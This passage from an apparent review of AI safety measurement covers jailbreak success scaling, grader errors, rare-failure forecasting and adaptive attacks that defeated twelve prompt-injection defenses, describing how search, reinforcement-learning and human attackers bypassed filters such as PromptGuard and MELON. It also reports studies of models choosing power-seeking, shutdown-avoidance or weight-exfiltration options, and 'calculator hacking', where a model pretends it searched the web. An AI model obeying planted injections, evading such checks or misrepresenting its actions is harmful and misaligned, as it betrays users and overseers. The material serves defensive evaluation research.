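*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits the same kind of distribution and explains why the more common method, drawing a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic axes, often misleads. The points all come from the same set of tries, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line also depends heavily on results at small N, where the power law may not yet hold. A small group of very hard requests barely affects the curve at 100 tries but can largely determine it at 10,000. The paper therefore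 recommends using most of the test attempts on requests that have not yet succeeded, because whether an easy request has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per try makes little difference over a long attack.

The variation in an attack's chance of success across requests also explains how a weak attack can overtake a strong one. An attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest has a 30% success rate however many tries it gets. An attack with a 5% chance on every request starts far behind but reaches 54% by the 15th try. Something similar happened in the comparison on GPT-4.1 mini, where random text changes overtook ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that defeats refusals, by the 15th try. Feng and colleagues found that the gap kept widening, and after 1,000 tries random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

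### Is it really a power law?

Biroli argues that no fixed exponent exists. In this account, which borrows from the physics of glass, each request sits behind a barrier, and every random variation of the wording adds a further barrier of random height. The chance that one answer to variation a of request b is harmful is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

(capped at 1), where A is the request's basic barrier, H is the extra barrier for that variation, and T is the sampling temperature. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the basic barriers, the average and spread of a quantity that sets how high the extra barriers tend to be, and the correlation between the basic barriers and that quantity.

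For the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted chance of success per try on a typical request fell from about one half before instruction and safety training to about 1% after it, according to the automated grader. The requests also varied much more in difficulty after training. A wide spread in difficulty makes a model weaker against short attacks, because some requests are easy, but stronger against very long ones, because a few are extremely hard.

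The total barrier in this model varies across requests roughly as a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. The exponent therefore grows slowly with N. On a smaller Qwen model, Biroli measured an exponent of about 0.1 at two tries and above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Doubling the number of tries removes about 7% of the remaining failures at an exponent of 0.1 and three quarters of them at an exponent of 2. A developer who measured only the early part of the curve and assumed that it continued would underestimate how often a long attack succeeds.

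Biroli tested the forecasts by fitting the statistical model to at most 100 variations per request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. Across two Qwen models and several ways of grading, the predictions were off by a factor of at most about 1.2. Predictions from SABER's Beta distribution were off by factors of roughly 1.3 to 2, and those from a plain power law by 1.4 to 20.

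This would make little difference in everyday testing of a model like the smaller Qwen. On that model, the Beta distribution did as well as Biroli's law up to about 300 tries, and the two diverged only when the model still refused fewer than one request in 1,000. At that point, a factor-of-two difference in the share still refused changes the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It would matter much more on a model that still refuses a sizable share of requests after thousands of tries. Biroli studied only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words instead of changing the text. A check with ordinary text changes on one model supported the same general form.

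Another disagreement concerns the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled models repeatedly with and without an added string of text that an algorithm had optimized to make them comply. Without the string, they found a power law. With it, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B gave way much faster, and the share of unbroken requests was closer to

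C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, and μ measures that minimum. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Halder and colleagues found that a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, still approximately followed a power law under attack.

Biroli replies that any finite list of requests should produce an exponential ending. Once every other request has succeeded, the average depends only on the hardest one, whose failures decay exponentially, as in the last column of the made-up test. Biroli checked this by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential ending came later in larger subsets, as it should if the explanation is right.

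The check is persuasive for Biroli's own data, but it does not settle the matter for Halder and colleagues. They used optimized strings, where Biroli used random variations, and a strong enough string could give every request a minimum chance of success. Running the same check on their data would help to settle the question. If the exponential ending stays at the same N as the list of requests grows, it is a property of the attack and the model. If it keeps moving to larger N, a longer list would contain requests that need more tries, and a developer should not conclude that every request will succeed within a few hundred.

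### Zero or merely very small

All these curves approach 100% because every request is assumed to have some chance of success. If a share c of requests has no chance, the curve levels off at 1 − c. With c at 5%, the success rate would not exceed 95%, however many times an attacker tried.

Training alone never brings a probability down to exactly zero, so a true zero usually requires something else, such as a filter that always blocks the request. But a chance of one in a trillion can be treated as zero for almost any purpose. A developer needs to know whether the chance is low enough that an attacker is unlikely to succeed in the tries available.

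Finite tests often can't show whether a request has no chance of succeeding or only a very small one. Suppose 5% of requests to one model have zero chance, while 5% of requests to another have a one-in-a-million chance per try. After 10,000 tries per request, the success rates should differ by only about 0.05 percentage points. After 10 million, practically every request to the second model would have succeeded, but still only 95% of requests to the first.

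The same problem affects the experiment in which Angell and colleagues sent each request 10,000 times without changing it. On Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests never produced a harmful answer. By the rule of three, each of those requests probably has a chance below 0.03% of producing one on any given try, but the chance could be just below that or zero. If it were 0.03%, another 10,000 tries would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

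Angell and colleagues found a way to measure smaller chances with fewer tries. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's chance of harm. The method can measure a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, which lowers the smallest measurable chance by a factor of 10 or 20. It still can't establish that a chance is zero, and it requires access to the model's internals.

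### Attempts that are not fresh draws

The forecasts assume that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Testers can break this assumption without noticing, as Zhang and colleagues did. One of their attacks used a fixed template, so each request always produced the same prompt, and they had set the model to always pick the most likely token. Their 100 tries per request were therefore one try repeated, apart from tiny numerical differences from processing requests in batches. Every stored answer was genuine, so reading the answers did not reveal the mistake. They turned on random sampling and ran everything again.

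They now recommend counting the different answers the model gives to each request and dividing by the number of tries. In their corrected experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't always mean there is an error, because a filter that blocks every try with the same stock message also produces identical answers.

The outcomes of different tries can also be partly related. Suppose half of all rewordings of a request have a 20% chance of success and the other half have none. An attacker who picks one rewording and samples 100 answers succeeds only if that rewording can work, so about half the time. An attacker who uses 100 different rewordings succeeds almost every time, even though the average chance per try is 10% in both cases. Biroli proves that, for any request, new variations are at least as effective as the same number of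 repeated answers to one variation. A forecast based on one way of repeating therefore may not apply to another.

The assumption fails completely for attackers who learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method, as does Biroli. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling to existing attacks that improve the prompt as they go, which raised their success rates by up to 37%. An attacker who can learn from the model's answers can also use random variation, so a forecast from random tries is best treated as a minimum for what such an attacker could achieve.

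### What the grader counts as a success

A forecast of the success rate is a forecast of the grader's verdicts, so even a very accurate one can be wrong about harm if the grader is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The measured success rate was 96.0% when the grader only looked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. They examined 50 of one model's answers, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

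Best-of-N attacks are especially exposed to false alarms from automated graders, because the false alarms accumulate over many tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people judged to be harmful. This is crude, because a request with many flagged answers is more likely to have produced a harmful one than a request with a single flagged answer. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request.

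The title refers to the finding that four graders, given equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, were right only slightly more often than chance. All the answers had already fooled or convinced another grader, so they were harder than a typical sample. Combining several graders did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer, while Feng and colleagues relied on automated graders. In one of the combinations Feng and colleagues tested, switching graders changed the success rate at 1,000 tries from 98% to 88%.

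A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for repeated verdicts and found that counting a success after a single harmful verdict gave rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than requiring ten in a row. The gap disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader. However, if a grader recognizes a harmful answer 95% of the time, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would miss about 40% of harmful answers, so the single-verdict rule may overstate real harm by less than the full gap.

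Grading errors can change the shape of the curve. If a grader wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers, every request appears to have at least that chance of success. No request then looks very hard, and the share of requests not yet broken eventually falls exponentially, even if some requests are perfectly safe. Biroli's main grader, Granite Guardian, flagged each of the 400 requests to the smaller Qwen model at least 90 times in 10,000 tries, but a human audit found that only 14% of its flags were correct. With a stricter grader, whose flags were correct 79% of the time, five requests never broke. When both graders had to agree, 39 never broke. The exponential decline began at around 100 tries with Granite Guardian but had not begun by 10,000 with the stricter grader, so false alarms probably caused at least part of the early decline.

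## Rare failures among very many ordinary requests

A popular chatbot answers so many requests that rare failures add up, even when each user asks only once and nobody is trying to cause a failure. If one request in a million leads to a harmful answer, a billion requests lead to about 1,000 harmful answers. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before release, and a test of that size would probably contain no failures.

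### Measuring risk before a failure appears

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use a small test to forecast the risk from a much larger number of queries. A single answer either shows the unwanted behavior or doesn't, but its probability is a matter of degree. Two queries that have so far produced only refusals may carry very different risks. They define the elicitation probability of a query x as

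p(x) = P(an answer sampled for x shows the behavior)

This is the per-attempt success probability under another name. For n queries, they then define three measures of risk:

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)

behavior frequency = P(p(x) > τ), for a random query x and a chosen threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. The measures can give very different results, as shown by two hypothetical systems with a million queries each.

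| | One query at 50%, the rest at zero | Every query at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Behavior frequency (τ = 30%) | one in a million | zero |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 63% |

The developer of the first system could fix it by finding one query and training on it. The second system is more likely to fail on at least one query, but it has no especially bad query to find. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability of eliciting a failure.

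### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

To forecast any of these measures, one needs to know how large the highest elicitation probabilities become as queries accumulate. Let Q(n) be the value that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a large family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

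log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, set the share to 1/n and solve for Q:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to best-of-N success rates.

Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives a Q of one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. It is 2.67 at n = 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 at n = 100,000, or about 1.7%. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have roughly a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it, even though the test probably produced no harmful answers.

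Jones and colleagues' main experiment covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, all meant to draw out one harmful fact. The queries were hostile, but the model that wrote them did not learn from the answers. To save money, the researchers mostly computed the probability of one fixed sentence containing the fact, directly from the model's token probabilities. This leaves out answers that state the same fact in other words.

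Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and for versions of those models that had not yet had instruction or safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have been off by a factor of thousands.

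The forecast was too low 34% of the time, an error that would falsely reassure a developer. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Its forecasts of behavior frequency were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with 6 or 7 for the line through the top ten scores. A modest error in the height of the tail produces a huge error in the estimate of how often queries cross a threshold.

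In a smaller check, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more often than not.

The researchers also tested for misaligned actions without any hostile queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the researchers measured how likely the model was to choose the worse of two options in questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger, at 14 points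 for the forecast and 18 for the bell curve, when no prompt in the test had made the worse option more likely than the better one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

### Whether the test resembles the traffic

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small public trial, but did not study what happens when usage changes. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests would be a millionfold increase.

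Even a test drawn from the same distribution as deployment can miss important rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of this type, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. No method of extrapolation can help if the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on this rare type.

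They tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They defined risk as the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low.

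This record is worse than that of the original experiments, where the forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random noise in the top few scores usually raises the forecast, while omitting a rare, risky kind of input from the test lowers it. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real traffic, which may explain the difference.

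Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores fall on a straight line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. However, the training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. An early version without a safeguard against this improved the forecast of how readily a model would leak a password, but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

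Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent-looking paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They could still predict the worst-case risk in 70% of the paraphrases from the other 30%. But this test extrapolated to little more than twice as many queries, and both groups probably included versions of the same requests.

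OpenAI has tested more directly whether future traffic resembles past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each, and had the new model answer instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in the new answers and compared those rates with the rates after release. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

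The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the change in what users asked mattered much less. This is good evidence for the same-distribution assumption in ordinary chat from one release to the next, but it does not cover users who adopt a new model for entirely new tasks.

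There may be little need for a simulation when behavior hardly changes between models. In 9 of the 20 categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor gave a better forecast than the simulation did. Replaying conversations also reveals only failures common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably be absent from a simulation of one million.

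Testers can measure rarer failures by choosing inputs that are likely to fail and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that ordinary sampling needs about 10 million trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. They found that errors on simple mathematics problems cluster around particular inputs. On one problem template, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on such inputs, they needed up to 156 times fewer trials for the same precision. Clustering also means that a model can look almost perfect on a test that omits the troublesome input.

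In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, make variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Because the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, these estimates can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but they don't directly measure how often users will see the problem.

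### When a nonzero rate is acceptable

Suppose a developer has a trustworthy failure rate r. With n requests and an average harm h per failure,

expected harm = n · r · h

If a model fails once in every ten million requests, a billion requests produce about 100 failures. That rate is acceptable if each failure is a rude answer, since hardly anyone would give up a useful product to spare 100 people some annoyance, but it is unacceptable if each failure is a disaster.

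When even one failure is too many, the chance of any failure matters more than the expected number of failures. The last column of the next table uses the rule of three: if m trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/m, with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in a billion requests | Chance of at least one | Clean trials needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
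| 1 in 10 million | 100 | nearly 100% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 300 billion |

The developer would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to show, from testing alone, that the chance of any failure is only about 1%. That is 300 times the traffic the test is meant to protect, and it would cost $300 million even at a tenth of a cent per trial. Grading would also be a problem, because a grader that misses one harmful answer in a thousand could miss the only failure in the whole test.

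Lowering the failure rate can also make a model less useful. Suppose retraining would eliminate the 100 rude answers but make the model wrongly refuse one ordinary request in 1,000. Preventing those 100 rude answers would then leave a million requests unanswered. For failures this mild, the developer should probably not retrain the model.

The expected-harm formula treats failures as separate events whose harms add up. This is reasonable for scattered rude answers, but less so if one cause produces many failures together. If a model gives bad advice about one medicine, a news story about that medicine could lead thousands of people to ask about it on the same day. An average measured over a quiet month would then greatly underestimate the harm.

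### What trained judgment can do

Much of what people want from a language model cannot be written as a fixed rule. Developers can write code that caps a refund, but they cannot write rules for how to break bad news kindly, when a joke would be unwelcome, or how much detail a beginner needs. Training on many examples can make good answers to such questions much more common. Developers don't need to list the situations in advance, and the model can often handle ones they never imagined.

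Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, argues that good judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, while a rule followed rigidly may defeat its own purpose. The company accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation.

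Lawfare counts only seven absolute prohibitions in the document, including one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and at least fourteen values for the model to weigh. That division fits the expected-harm calculation well. However, training a model to follow a prohibition is still a way of shaping its behavior, and it doesn't provide the guarantee that a payment limit in software can.

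Trained judgment is most suitable in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where errors are small, visible and correctable. If a model begins answering too curtly, users complain, the developer retrains it, and little damage is done in the meantime. Calculator hacking fits this setting less well. Each instance does little harm, but users may not notice that the model never searched. OpenAI could count the cases because its automated graders also read the model's reasoning, so correction depended on monitoring that most users could not do themselves.

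An ordinary request can also lead to an irreversible error, even with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder may misunderstand the instruction and delete the only copy of someone's work. Good average behavior prevents most such mistakes, but the permissions the operator gives the agent determine how bad the remaining ones can be.

### How safety engineers handle very small probabilities

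Aviation has long required more harmful failures to be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, classes failures by severity, from no effect on safety to catastrophic, and gives an acceptable probability for each class. The best-known figure allows each potentially fatal failure at most once per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from aiming for less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours, and dividing that rate among about 100 possible failures on a large aircraft that could each be fatal.

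Engineers cannot confirm such a figure for software by running it and waiting for failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement would also take too long. In one of their examples, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years.

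Having several programs vote would not make the calculation reliable either. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people who write programs separately can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program had shared failures far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli show that shared failures could make a system fail about 300 times as often as the independent calculation implies and still be unlikely to appear in 100 years of testing. A developer who uses one language model to check another, and multiplies their failure rates, likewise risks underestimating how often both will fail together.

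Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. An AI system that makes a few important decisions a day, and whose answers are easy to check, may qualify for the exception. A chatbot with a billion users does not, because it would need a far lower failure rate per request.

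The FAA says that so many things can lead to an aircraft evacuation that it cannot determine the probability of the relevant scenarios. For certain cabin safety equipment, it therefore accepts requirements for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead of a calculated probability. An AI developer who cannot show that a disastrous action is rare enough can similarly build the system so that the model has no way to carry it out.

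## Defenses tested by attackers who adapt, and what theory says about guarantees

Developers can also search for a model's worst failures and train on them, as Paul Christiano proposed in 2016. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried this on a toy problem that Christiano suggested. A system was given three sentences of a story and had to write one more in which no character was injured. The researchers treated an injury as a catastrophe and hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never wrote one.

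In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to block a language model's continuations when they seemed to contain an injury. They made the classifier so cautious that it rejected more than half of the continuations. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

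This adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. It made no visible difference on ordinary stories in a large random test, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original system by random sampling would take about 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

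The researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated probability of an injury was 0.1%. The researchers also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

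They left open the possibility that adversarial training can work. Their models were small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and they had updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks. A larger model would probably recognize the exploding eyes, but an attacker would then look for another sentence that fools it.

### Twelve defenses and the attacks that broke them

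Many published defenses score far better than Redwood's classifier, often because their designers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

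All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers used four versions of it:

- **Gradients.** With access to a model's internals, a program can calculate which replacement words would most raise the chance of the output it wants. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable on text and used it against only one defense.
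- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model had five tries per session and saw the defended system's answer and a score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per target and updated the attacking model to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
- **Search.** A program kept a pool of earlier attempts, each with the agent's response and a score from 1 to 10. It repeatedly showed some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for better ones, using up to 800 queries to the defended system.
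- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text they had planted.

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for measuring prompt injection. On three of the four models they tried, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded between 1% and 28% of the time, while the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, resisted better. The third defense, RPO, adds wording that an algorithm has optimized to prevent harmful answers. The reinforcement learning attack defeated it on 98% of harmful requests,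 and the gradient attack on 96%.

Three other defenses, circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Random variation had succeeded against circuit breakers on 52% of requests in the best-of-N experiments, while an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded on 100%. StruQ is meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in the data it processes, but the attackers got the model to print a phrase of their choice in every case they tried. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search attack raised it to 96%.

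Four defenses are filters, separate models that look for injections and block them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many real notes.

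The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the word. Reinforcement learning bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the planted text was probably the cause. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defense worked. With full knowledge, the attacking model soon found texts that affected the two runs differently, and the rate rose to 95%.

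The choice of underlying model also mattered, as the AgentDojo results show.

| Defense | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
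| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the search attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. A developer who relied on the fixed attack alone would have thought the model immune. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

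Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also have broken GPT-5 Mini almost every time. Their search attack did not show this, but the contest results support their view. On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack tried, some of which used GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 69% and at least one contestant succeeded on every one. The comparison favors the contestants, since many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

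Most of the contestants' submissions failed. In the challenge that combined prompt sandwiching with GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% worked. If each submission independently had a 0.2% chance of success, 500 of them would produce at least one success 63% of the time, so a contest with hundreds of people can break a defense that stops nearly every attempt.

These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers did not test them all in the same way. They also left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on those designs were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

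The result had a precedent in image recognition, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defenses published at leading machine learning conferences. The designers had already tried to test these defenses with adaptive attacks, so a defense that withstands its designer's attacks may still fail against a better one.

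### Were the attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break, so they gave attackers advantages that few criminals have: 800 tries, access to a filter's confidence score and a description of the defense. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defense instead of the weakness of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

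Their data also suggest that the attackers did not need all the queries and information available to them. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defense. MELON failed most of the time against a search that used no information about it, and the contestants did not know which defenses, if any, they faced.

A better reason for doubt is that real attackers may get little feedback. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it, and a company can limit queries or close suspicious accounts. But attackers can often practice on their own copy of the product and plant only the text that worked. A defense that forces them to do this still stops careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some value for this reason. Whether that is enough depends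 on what a successful attack is worth, and their study did not measure attackers' costs.

Later studies have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defenses on a small open-weight model and concluded that a defense chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once an attacker optimizes against it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defending models resisted less well as the attacking models became more capable, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

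The failure of an adaptive attack may be weak evidence that a defense is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tested an attack that learns from its successes. The attack never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack's learning method may never have got started. It claims only that the training method resists fixed attacks, which is a narrower and more accurate claim than many papers make.

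*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared trained behavior with a rule in code. An adaptive attacker made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defense that depended on the model's own behavior eventually failed. The only defense that held was a check in the application's code on each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that result would put the failure rate below 0.02% for attacks of the same kind, though a new kind of attack could still get past the check.

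### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behavior?

All of this evidence comes from particular attacks on particular systems. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a behavior with any probability above zero, some prompt makes that behavior likely.

They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

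P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad generator before anyone has written a prompt. Good training makes α tiny. A prompt then works like evidence about which generator is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the bad one after a prompt s are

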